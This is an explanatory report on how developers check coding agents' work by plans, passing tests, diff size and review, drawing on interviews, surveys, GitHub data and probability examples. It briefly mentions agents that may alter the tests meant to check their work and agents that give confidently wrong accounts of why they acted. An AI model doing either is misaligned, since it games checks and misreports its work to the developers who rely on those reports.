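# How developers judge coding agents' work by plans, passing tests and small diffs

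## Why developers judge agent code by indirect signals

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a change to a piece of software, edits the files, runs commands and returns the finished change with little step-by-step direction. Developers give agents anything from a one-line fix to a whole new feature, and at some companies agents now write most of the code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its agent Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's own codebase as of May 2026. A person usually still decides whether to keep a change. Reading every line and working out what it does takes time and requires knowing the surrounding code well, so developers rely on signs they can check faster: whether the agent's plan sounds sensible, whether the tests pass, how long the change is,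 how the agent describes it, and whether a second agent agrees.

Plans, passing tests and small diffs are signals, meaning things that are easy to observe and that a developer uses to judge code without reading it in full. A signal is useful to the extent that it appears more often with good code than with bad code. Most problems with signals arise because one that nearly always accompanies good code can still accompany a lot of bad code.

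### From request to merge

Suppose a developer at a small online shop gives a coding agent this prompt: "Let customers enter a discount code at checkout. Each customer may use a code once." The agent searches the shop's code, finds the files that handle checkout and writes a plan to add a box to the checkout page, subtract the discount from the total, record who has used which code, and write some tests. A plan is the steps or design that an agent states or receives before it changes code. The developer reads the agent's plan, finds nothing odd and tells the agent to go ahead.

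The agent then edits four files, runs the program, gets an error message, fixes the cause and runs the program again. The developer sees little of this unless they watch the screen. Next the agent runs the test suite, a set of programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with expected results. The older tests are meant to catch regressions, things that worked before a change and fail after it. If paying by card worked yesterday and the card test fails today, the agent has broken something. The agent also writes three tests for the new feature. They check that a valid discount code lowers the total, that a nonsense code is refused, and that the same account cannot use a code twice. All the tests, old and new, pass.

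The agent gives the developer a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes, and a work report, which is the agent's own account of what it changed, checked and finished. The developer can see the diff's length at a glance, for example 140 lines added and 6 removed. The developer then turns the diff into a pull request, a change proposed for review before it joins the main code. A colleague may comment on it, send it back or approve it. To merge a pull request is to accept it into the main code. A merge does not prove that the code is right, so a count of merged pull requests only measures how many changes people accepted.

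By now the developer has received a reasonable plan, passing test results, a small diff and a tidy report, but has not yet read any of the code.

### Three senses of "correct"

People who argue about agents' code often mean different things by "correct", and whether the shop's change is correct depends on which meaning they use.

In the narrowest sense, code is correct if it passes the tests. Researchers like this definition because a computer can check it. In SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks, agents fix real problems from GitHub, a site that hosts code, and hidden tests score the fixes. The discount feature is correct in this sense because it passes all its tests.

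On a stricter reading, the code must meet the written request, which was to limit the discount to one use per customer. Suppose the agent's code identifies customers by email address, exactly as typed. Someone who checks out as a guest twice, once with a capital letter in the address and once without, then counts as two people and gets the discount twice. None of the tests covers this case, so the code passes them even though it doesn't meet the request.

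Now suppose the agent fixes the address problem. The shop's refund page calculates refunds from the list price, which every customer paid until today. A customer who returns shoes bought at a discount will therefore receive more than they paid. The prompt did not mention refunds, and no older test covers a discounted order because the shop had never had one. "Correct" on its own means doing what the requester needs, including requirements nobody stated, without breaking anything else, so the change is wrong even though it does everything the prompt asked. If the developer merges it because the signals looked good, it becomes a missed error. It is also a latent defect, an error that passes tests and review and appears later, in this case when a customer first returns discounted shoes.

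Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Position*. They say that checking an agent's work means finding out whether it satisfies both the explicit requirements and the implicit constraints, and that unit tests, which exercise small pieces of a program, capture only a narrow part of that. They add that tests an agent writes along with the code are not independent evidence, because the developer must also check whether the tests express the intent. In the shop's third test, for example, the agent missed the possibility of two spellings of one address, just as it had when writing the code. *Position* is a position paper and does not measure how often this happens.

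Tests can also fail good code. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations, and 18 of them described lacking a trustworthy sign that an agent's output was good. One complained that existing tests become the standard simply because they exist, even when they are out of date and the agent's solution is better. Another said there may be no agreed test for some qualities, such as how easy the code will be to maintain.

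### What it costs to read everything

Many teams still require developers to read agents' code carefully, which seems like the natural way to check that it is correct in the full sense, but developers can only do so much of it.

The largest measurement, by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, covers 300 million work events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes the method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes at a company when agents arrived with changes at companies that adopted them at other times, so that industry-wide trends cancel out. After adoption, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved batches of edits) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The average review time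 for a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request and asked for changes nearly twice as often. The rate at which companies finished the tasks and features on their lists showed no statistically significant change.

The 49% increase is in elapsed days between submission and merge, and a pull request may well spend most of that time waiting for review. The share of employees who review code also grew, by 14%, while total employment did not change detectably. Spreading 23% more pull requests over 14% more reviewers gives each reviewer about 8% more, though this is a rough estimate because it divides one average by another. That increase is much smaller than the increase in time to merge. Repeated rounds of correction probably account for part of the difference, and a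 small extra load can greatly lengthen a queue when reviewers have no spare time. The near-doubling of requests for changes is perhaps more informative than the time to merge, though either worse code or stricter reviewers could explain it.

Some evidence points the other way. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data and calls Chen and Stratton its collaborators, described an earlier version of the paper covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. At that point, the company thought code quality was holding up and saw pull requests moving through faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) also summarises earlier studies in which agents' pull requests merged faster, although reviewers accepted them less often. A fast merge may mean an easy change or a cursory review. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if agents' code comes to need less manual checking,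 but Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) notes that their data do not yet show this.

A separate economic study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between human effort and AI effort, which means they replace each other poorly. The elasticity would be zero if the two had to be used in fixed proportions, and it is higher when one can more easily replace the other. At 0.25, more code from agents adds rather little to finished software unless the people around the agents can also do more.

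Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In the survey, 45% called review capacity the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 67% said pull requests had grown, and 38% said review had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, against 25% who said it had sped up. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has a commercial interest in a finding that human review is overstretched.

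Much of what developers call manual review seems to consist of reading indirect signals. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

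Developers rely on indirect signals partly because agents can produce more code than people have time to read. Lyu and colleagues interviewed an agent developer who recalled that a week's commits used to hold a few hundred lines and now hold 10,000 or 20,000, and that coworkers had begun to give up on reading them. This is one person's recollection, not an average. At an assumed reading speed of 300 lines an hour, the old week's commits took about an hour to read, while 15,000 lines would take 50 hours, which is more than a working week. Another interviewee's organisation went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase in the yearly rate.

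Length is only part of what makes a change hard to review. Wang and colleagues found that agents' fixes on one version of SWE-bench were consistently longer than the reference fixes for the same problems, so reviewers have more to read for the same result. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational also blamed pressure to be productive and colleagues who take poor care of the pull requests they submit. A reviewer has to work out why each change was written as it was, and when an agent wrote the code, there may be no colleague who knows. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change reach.

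Perhaps developers should not want to read all of an agent's code. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, until compilers, programs that translate readable code into machine instructions, took over. Almost nobody inspects a compiler's output today, and one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees expects the same to happen with AI. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) traces how, after the FORTRAN compiler of 1957, inspection was replaced with mathematical proofs of correctness, standard test programs, checks on individual translations and, by 2011, large-scale testing with random programs. Trust in compilers therefore also rests on indirect evidence, but that evidence is strong and took decades to build. Ferris and Bonilla add that the comparison is limited because a compiler starts from an exact text, while a coding agent has to guess what an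 incomplete request means and may alter the tests that are supposed to check its work.

One case shows how indirect signals can fail. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a healthcare practice's software. She could not review the code, so she relied on tests, monitors and reviewing agents. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so checks that never ran did not lower the score. To the operator, everything seemed fine despite these failures. The case covers one operator and one platform, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

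Experienced programmers who could read the code also steer agents largely through prompts, plan approval and validation. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for how people choose when finding the best option would take more time or information than they have. They decide what is good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. A developer who merges once the plan makes sense and the tests pass is satisficing, and how well that works depends on how many wrong changes also meet the standard.

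### What one signal can tell

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 700 are fully correct and 300 are wrong. The developer accepts every change that shows one signal, such as a passing test suite. If 98% of the correct changes and 40% of the wrong ones show that signal, the developer accepts 686 correct changes and 120 wrong ones, so about 15% of the changes that go into the main code are wrong. Of the 194 rejected changes, 14 were correct.

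Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

P(correct | signal) = P(signal | correct) × P(correct) ÷ [P(signal | correct) × P(correct) + P(signal | wrong) × P(wrong)]

With the numbers above this is 0.98 × 0.70 ÷ (0.98 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30), or 0.686 ÷ 0.806, which is 0.85.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before a developer sees the signal, the odds that a change is correct are 700 to 300, or 2.33 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the signal appears for correct changes divided by the rate for wrong ones, here 0.98 ÷ 0.40 = 2.45. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives about 5.7 to 1, which is again a probability of 85%. A ratio of 1 would mean the signal carried no information, and 2.45 is not far above that.

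In this example, a missing signal is much more informative than a present one. It occurs for 2% of correct changes and 60% of wrong ones, so it lowers the chance that a change is correct from 70% to about 7%. Developers have good reason to stop at a failing test run, but they tend to put too much confidence in a passing one.

The result also depends heavily on how good the agent's work was to begin with. Here are the same signal and the same two rates, applied to 1,000 changes from agents of different quality:

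| Correct changes before checking | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong | Share of wrong changes that are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (90%) | 922 | 40 | 4% | 40% |
| 700 (70%) | 806 | 120 | 15% | 40% |
| 500 (50%) | 690 | 200 | 29% | 40% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. One is the share of accepted changes that are wrong, which measures how much bad code a team is taking in. The other is the share of wrong changes that are accepted, which measures how well the signal stops bad code and stays constant throughout the table. A team that switches to a better agent will see fewer failures in production and may credit its tests, even though the tests let through the same fraction of wrong changes as before. If the team then gives the agent harder work, a smaller proportion of its changes will be correct and the failures will return.

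A single accuracy score doesn't show how many wrong changes a developer accepts. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the verifiability of an agent's work by how often a person's judgement agrees with the true verdict. In the middle row of the table, the developer judges 866 of the 1,000 changes correctly, compared with 700 for someone who accepts everything. In the top row the score is 942, which looks excellent, but the developer still accepts 40 of the 100 wrong changes.

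Making the signal appear for more of the correct changes would therefore help little. If it appeared for all 700 of them instead of 98%, the share of accepted changes that are wrong would drop only from 14.9% to 14.6%. That share would fall to about 4% if the signal appeared for 10% of the wrong changes instead of 40%. The number of wrong changes accepted also grows with volume. A team that produces 23% more changes, the rise Chen and Stratton found in pull requests, accepts 148 wrong ones instead of 120 at the same rates.

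The calculation treats every wrong change as equally bad, though a misaligned button would cost a shop owner less than a year of overpaid refunds. It also covers only one signal. A second signal would multiply the odds in the same way only if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

The larger difficulty is that a real team does not know its own rates. It sees 806 changes pass and 194 fail, but many different rates could produce those totals. For example, they would be the same if only 600 of the changes were correct and the signal appeared for 218 of the 400 wrong ones, but 27% of the accepted changes would then be wrong instead of 15%. The team can distinguish these cases only through later failures or by checking a sample of accepted changes. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track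 no code review metrics at all.

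## What studies have seen developers do

When developers say in surveys that they review agents' code manually, it is rarely clear how much of that code they read. Since early 2025, several research groups have looked more closely by interviewing developers, watching them work, and counting the reviews and comments people leave on GitHub.

### Seventeen developers describe their checks

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the fullest account of how developers check agents' work. The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, on separate teams. The researchers had not intended this, but confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part. They wanted experienced developers who used agents heavily. Sixteen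 of the participants used agents several times a week or daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years.

Participants explained what overseeing an agent meant to them, and the interviewer asked what they did before, during and after a run. The analysis took three rounds of coding (labelling passages by topic). Dhanorkar first labelled actions, practices and difficulties, then grouped the labels into 13 themes. In the third round, Dhanorkar and Passi condensed the themes into two categories: the forms oversight takes, and the heuristics, or effort-saving rules of thumb, that developers use when oversight gets too hard.

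Developers oversaw agents in four ways. In what the researchers call a priori control, developers set limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete, or maintain a file of standing instructions. In co-planning, the developer works out the steps with the agent and sometimes writes the few crucial lines of code as a guide. In real-time monitoring, the developer watches the agent work and stops it when it goes wrong. Post hoc review covers whatever the developer does with the finished change. The researchers acknowledge that this order partly reflects their questions, which followed the same sequence.

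Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. On production software they mostly handed over small tasks that took an agent a minute or less, so there was little to watch. They talked most about reviewing the work afterward, which many found hard. One developer wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while figuring out code she had not written. Others complained that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

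### Four shortcuts for post hoc review

Five participants assumed that if the agent's plan looked good, its code would be good too. Four of them had programmed for more than ten years. One said that he looks at the plan, mentions anything he dislikes and doesn't care what the agent does in between. Another had found it too slow to criticise every step, so he settles the product requirements, technical specification and task list before the agent writes any code, and expects the agent to follow them. Judging work by its plan depends on the agent following that plan, and participants knew that agents sometimes don't. One estimated that an agent is wrong about why it did something in 10% of cases, and added that it sounds confident anyway.

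In Dhanorkar and colleagues' wording, the heuristic about tests is that passing results guarantee correct code, but the participants they quote were more careful. An engineering manager took a pass as a sign that the agent had done the job. An experienced developer said he has the agent run tests they have agreed on and show him the results, because he can spot a failing test faster than a faulty line and send the agent back to fix the code. But he also described going through the changed files one by one, as he would with a colleague's code. A third participant said that developers could one day stop looking at source code altogether, if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted.

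Developers also skimmed the agent's work, on the assumption that a quick look would reveal any serious problem. The researchers call this eyeballing. One engineering manager spot-checked that the agent had not missed an important file, and for large pull requests he asked the agent to diagram how data moves through the code. Another participant looked over the method signatures, the lines that name each piece of code and list its inputs, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. He then compared the agent's closing summary with the reasons it had given as it worked. Both had more material than they could read, but the diagram and the summary came from the same agent whose work they were checking.

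The remaining heuristic is to trust the agent when the developer knows too little to judge its work. One developer with more than ten years' experience said she usually has to trust the model about the details of a code library she has never used. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit", but he admitted he was no judge of Go, so reading all of the code did not mean he could evaluate it. The engineering manager who makes spot checks gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident when their answers are similar. He was also among the five who relied on plans, so one person may use several of these shortcuts.

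Other participants reviewed agents' code closely. One reads and approves every line of serious software, because colleagues who decide how to combine systems count on him to know exactly how his part works. Another said that in an existing codebase he sometimes reviews an agent's code more strictly than a person's. Developers were much less strict about prototypes. One who only needs something to demonstrate lets the agent "run wild", and another gives agents unrestricted freedom on such work. That is sensible if the prototype is thrown away, since a mistake in a demonstration does little harm.

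Dhanorkar and Passi initially disagreed about their findings. One saw the heuristics as risky shortcuts and the other saw them as ways of coping. They went back to the interviews to look at why people used them and concluded that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary for reviewing well enough. This settles why developers use the heuristics but not how risky they are, because a developer with no practical alternative to a shortcut can still let serious errors through by using it. The published discussion leaves open which heuristics are worth keeping and which are dangerous.

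Interviews can establish that a practice exists, since one clear description is enough, and participants' explanations are good evidence of why they adopted it. The over-representation of Microsoft matters little for either purpose, but it matters a great deal for estimating how common the practice is. A count of five participants out of 17 is not such an estimate anyway, because the interviewer did not ask every participant about each heuristic. Interviews are even less able to show how often a heuristic fails, because developers cannot report missed errors that nobody has discovered. To measure the failure rate, someone would have to independently check changes that developers accepted on the strength of a plan or a test run and determine which were wrong.

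### Small changes through splitting the work

In the interviews, developers described small changes as part of co-planning, when they split a task into pieces before the agent starts, and not as one of the four heuristics. In the shop example, the developer might first ask for the box on the checkout page, then for the discount's effect on the total, and then for the record of who has used which code. Each request would produce a short diff that the developer could check before making the next one.

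Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants gave several reasons for working this way. One wanted pieces with few side effects that he could test separately. Another said that a narrow task confines the changes to fewer files. A third was thinking about the decisions an agent makes unasked. When a request specifies a function's inputs and outputs, the agent has little to guess, but a broad request leaves it to make choices without knowing the rest of the application. By this reasoning, a diff is small because the developer has already made most of the decisions. A short diff produced from a vague request looks the same in a pull request, even though the developer has not made those decisions.

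Direct observation confirms that developers split tasks. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents on tasks of their own choosing, for 45 minutes each, between August and October 2025. The agents carried out a median of 1.8 steps per prompt across participants. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

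Developers who split up the work also had better results in an earlier study, *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025). It observed 19 Microsoft developers working on 33 open issues (unresolved bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects they had contributed to. All used the agent in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Those who divided an issue into steps succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who gave the agent the whole issue at once.

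That gap is large, but splitting the task may not have caused all of it. Participants chose their own approach, and those who worked in steps also wrote more prompts (an average of 11 per issue, compared with 7) and more often read the existing code themselves. The comparison is based on about 30 issues. A fix counted as successful if the participant was satisfied enough to submit it, so the percentages measure how often developers accepted the result, not whether small changes are safer.

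Reviewers also pay attention to the size of a pull request. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they judge pull requests written by people and by AI. Because an agent has no reputation on the team, respondents put less weight on the author's track record for AI-authored pull requests, and mentioned instead the limited size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent.

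### How much of the code developers read

Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers work with coding agents. Nine worked on tasks within their own expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. These three were suspicious of the agent. Two refused to let it install extra packages, and one used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, to find out why the agent's code wasn't working properly. The last participant wrote his own code and used the agent to explain how the existing system worked.

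These results look much more reassuring than the interviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well, whereas the three developers described by Huang and colleagues found another way to check its work. Huang and colleagues' survey of 99 other experienced developers also suggests that developers are cautious. Twenty-three respondents called agents unsuitable for producing code that needs no changes or checking, and only five called them suitable. The paper also cites Becker and colleagues' study of experienced open-source maintainers, 75% of whom said they read every line of AI-generated code.

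Developers probably read less code in ordinary work than Huang and colleagues found. The participants they observed knew that a researcher was recording them, and few people will approve code without reading it under those conditions. The sessions and most of the steps were also short, so it was feasible to read every change. For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 invitations to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub and received 249 responses, before exclusions. The results are probably a fair picture of the way careful developers work when they have time.

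Kumar and colleagues measured this in finer detail by coding screen recordings prompt by prompt. Participants followed the agent live on 84% of their prompts. When the agent changed code, they examined the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. After 23% of prompts they didn't check the diff or explanation any further, apparently because they had seen enough while the agent worked. Even with a researcher present, developers skipped the diff after about a third of code changes. They may have read some of that code later, since developers sometimes accept a change intending to check it afterwards, and a later diff can include earlier edits.

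The 84% figure also seems to contradict Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose participants rarely watched their agents, but the circumstances were quite different. Only three of Kumar and colleagues' 19 participants had used Cursor before, and people tend to watch a new tool closely. They were also in a one-hour session with nothing else to do while the agent ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants were describing their daily routine with tools they knew. Habits may change with experience, though three people are too few to establish a trend. The three who had used Cursor before read the agent's explanations after 18% of its code changes, compared with 35% for the other participants, but looked at diffs about as often.

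Reviewers report stricter requirements than the interviews describe. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases for AI-authored changes, compared with 28.5% for human-authored ones, and fewer chose test coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. If they were unsure about part of a change and had no time to check it, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request and 19.4% a human-authored one.

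Part of the difference may come from the respondents' role. Rahman and colleagues asked about judging submitted pull requests, and people may well be stricter with those than with the output of an agent they ran themselves. Stated distrust may also have little effect on decisions. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers code revisions labelled as human or AI work and asked whether they would accept them. The label made no statistically detectable difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

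### The reasons developers give

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied what developers write in public to find out why review becomes shallow. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model labelled the passages, with each label tied to a verbatim quotation, and the researchers combined the labels by hand into a causal theory.

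The problem usually starts with volume, because reviewers who have more code than they can read begin to skim. One writer imagined an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in a sprint, typically a few weeks. Fatigue adds to the problem. Another writer felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI code than after spending twice as long writing code. Agents write tidy, conventional code, and several writers said this polish makes reviewers relax because people associate clean code with a competent author. Writers also complained that they had to work out the intention behind a change before they could judge it.

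Some writers had reacted in the opposite way. One reads every line of AI code as if it came from a confident junior developer of moderate ability. Agarwal and colleagues think that seeing an agent give different answers to the same request encourages this scepticism. The same reviewer could then trust polished code at one time and doubt it at another, depending on how the agent had behaved recently.

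These are people's own explanations, and the researchers present their theory as claims to test. The 3,100 items are documents, so they do not represent 3,100 separate developers. People with strong opinions write more than others, some articles come from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the material. The same reasons recur in the interviews, though. One participant complained about the volume of agent-generated code, and others complained that it felt distant from their own.

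Developers who worry about missed errors do not necessarily want to check more often. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 experienced users before building a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. The most common concern, shared by 13 users, was subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. These answers don't measure how many bugs the users missed, but they suggest that many developers rely on occasional checks while suspecting that those checks miss things.

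### What GitHub records add

GitHub stores reviews, comments and approvals for far more changes than researchers could observe directly, but it does not record whether anyone read the code. An approval without comments may follow an hour of study or a few seconds' glance, and a developer may have read the agent's code in an editor before anyone opened a pull request. Researchers can therefore measure only visible reviewing from these records, which is the closest large-scale measure available of how much agent code people read.

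Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. They then compared agents' and people's pull requests within projects that had both. Worked out from their counts, the shares are:

| Pull requests | Number | No review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by a person, with or without AI |
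|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

The top row suggests that people hardly review agents' work. The other two rows suggest that much of this is due to the kind of project, because within the same projects people reviewed agents' pull requests about as often as human ones. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix something, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to a bare "thanks", so even these figures overstate how much evaluation took place.

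Among merged pull requests, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent, while the corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The researchers warn that several of their trends change direction depending on defensible choices like this one.

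Developers can also review agents' work more lightly as they gain practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of the pull requests did not shrink, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

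Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers see many acceptable changes and start to check less carefully. They emphasize that the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also reduced their comments the most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out.

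Other records show reviewers doing more. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The rise in review comments that Chen and Stratton found is consistent with this. The trend Agarwal and colleagues found may be compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding, although Agarwal and colleagues see the two as opposites. Agarwal and colleagues looked at whether any person reviewed a change, mostly after mid-2025, while Yu and colleagues looked at how much experienced reviewers said, in data that ends around that time. A project could start requiring a human approval for every agent's pull request while the people who give those approvals look less closely at each one.

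## Reading the plan instead of the code

A developer can read an agent's plan in a minute or two, before there is any code to review. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a good plan as a sign that the code would be good too. That inference holds only if the plan fits what the requester needs, the agent follows it, and the code for each step works. Reading the plan mostly helps a developer judge whether it fits those needs, and gives little evidence about what the agent does afterwards.

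### How a good plan can end in wrong code

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to email customers when a sold-out item comes back. The agent proposes four steps:

1. Add a "Notify me" button to the page of each sold-out item.
2. Save the customer's email address with the item.
3. When the item's stock rises above zero, email everyone on its list.
4. Remove each address once the email has gone out.

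The agent plans to save the item but not the size. The shop sells shoes, so a customer who takes a size 38 will get an email when size 45s arrive. The plan reads well but doesn't fit the need, and code that followed it perfectly would have the same mistake.

Suppose the developer notices this and adds sizes to the plan, so that the plan is now right. The agent builds the button, the list and the email, fixes an error in the email code, and never gets to the fourth step. As a result, customers get another email every time the shoes come back into stock.

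In another run, the developer approves the same plan and the agent carries out all four steps, but its code for the last step deletes every request saved under the customer's address. A customer waiting for two pairs of shoes hears about one pair and never about the other.

The chance that a change comes out right by way of its plan is a product:

P(plan fits the need) × P(agent follows it, given that it fits) × P(code works, given both)

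If each is 90%, an invented figure, the product is about 73%. It would rise to 81% if the developer caught and corrected every misfit in the plan. Reading alone could not raise it further, though a more detailed plan might. The product also leaves out changes that turn out correct in some other way. For example, an agent may discover halfway through that the shop stores stock by size and depart from the plan to allow for it, so a departure is not always an error.

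### Writing the specification first

Some developers focus mostly on the documents that come before the code. This is called specification-driven development. The developer and the agent first write a specification of what the software should do, then usually a plan for building it and a list of tasks, and the agent works from these. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them added since the start of 2025.

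A specification can control the code loosely or strictly. In the loosest approach, which *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls spec-first, the specification guides the initial code and may then go out of date. In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the specification current and uses tests to check that the code matches it. In spec-as-source development, people edit the specification and the agent generates the code from it.

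The strongest argument for working this way is that a misunderstanding is easier to fix before anyone has built on it. Adding "and size" to the shop's plan takes a few seconds. If the omission were found after a month of use, the shop would have to change its stored records, and the addresses already collected would have no sizes. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) adds that the specification is the one thing a developer can review before any code exists. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan after a vague request so that the agent doesn't do a lot of work, at some expense, in the wrong direction. Another finds code much less tiring to review after telling the agent exactly how to build it.

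Evidence for the general claim that late fixes cost more is mixed. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported the effect in 1976. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), Boehm and Victor Basili later wrote that a fix after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as one during requirements and design, but closer to five times as much for small, non-critical systems. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to resolve issues later. All 171 used the same development process, created by the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers suggest that modern tools have made late changes easier than in the days of punch cards.

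By the same reasoning, coding agents should make late changes even easier, since an agent can rewrite a feature in minutes. But the developer's attention is still scarce. A developer who finds a misunderstanding in the plan doesn't have to review the code built on it, and may also catch a mistake that would be nearly invisible in a diff. These seem better reasons to read plans than Boehm's multiples.

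Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a controlled experiment to test the effect of writing a specification before prompting. They gave each of 72 people one of two short Python tasks whose descriptions left rules unstated, and had them write the program with ChatGPT running GPT-4o, now an old model. One group started prompting immediately. A second group first filled in a simple template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third filled in a longer template that also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, how to treat unusual cases and how to break ties.

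People who had written nothing down failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests, compared with 19.7 for those with the simple template and 11.4 for those with the detailed one. The simple template hardly helped, while the detailed one nearly halved the failures. The detailed template also made people more cautious. They underestimated their pass rate by about 22 percentage points, whereas those who had written nothing down overestimated theirs by about 23. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The difference in failures was highly significant in a simple comparison of the groups but not in a more complex model after correction for multiple comparisons, so its exact size is uncertain.

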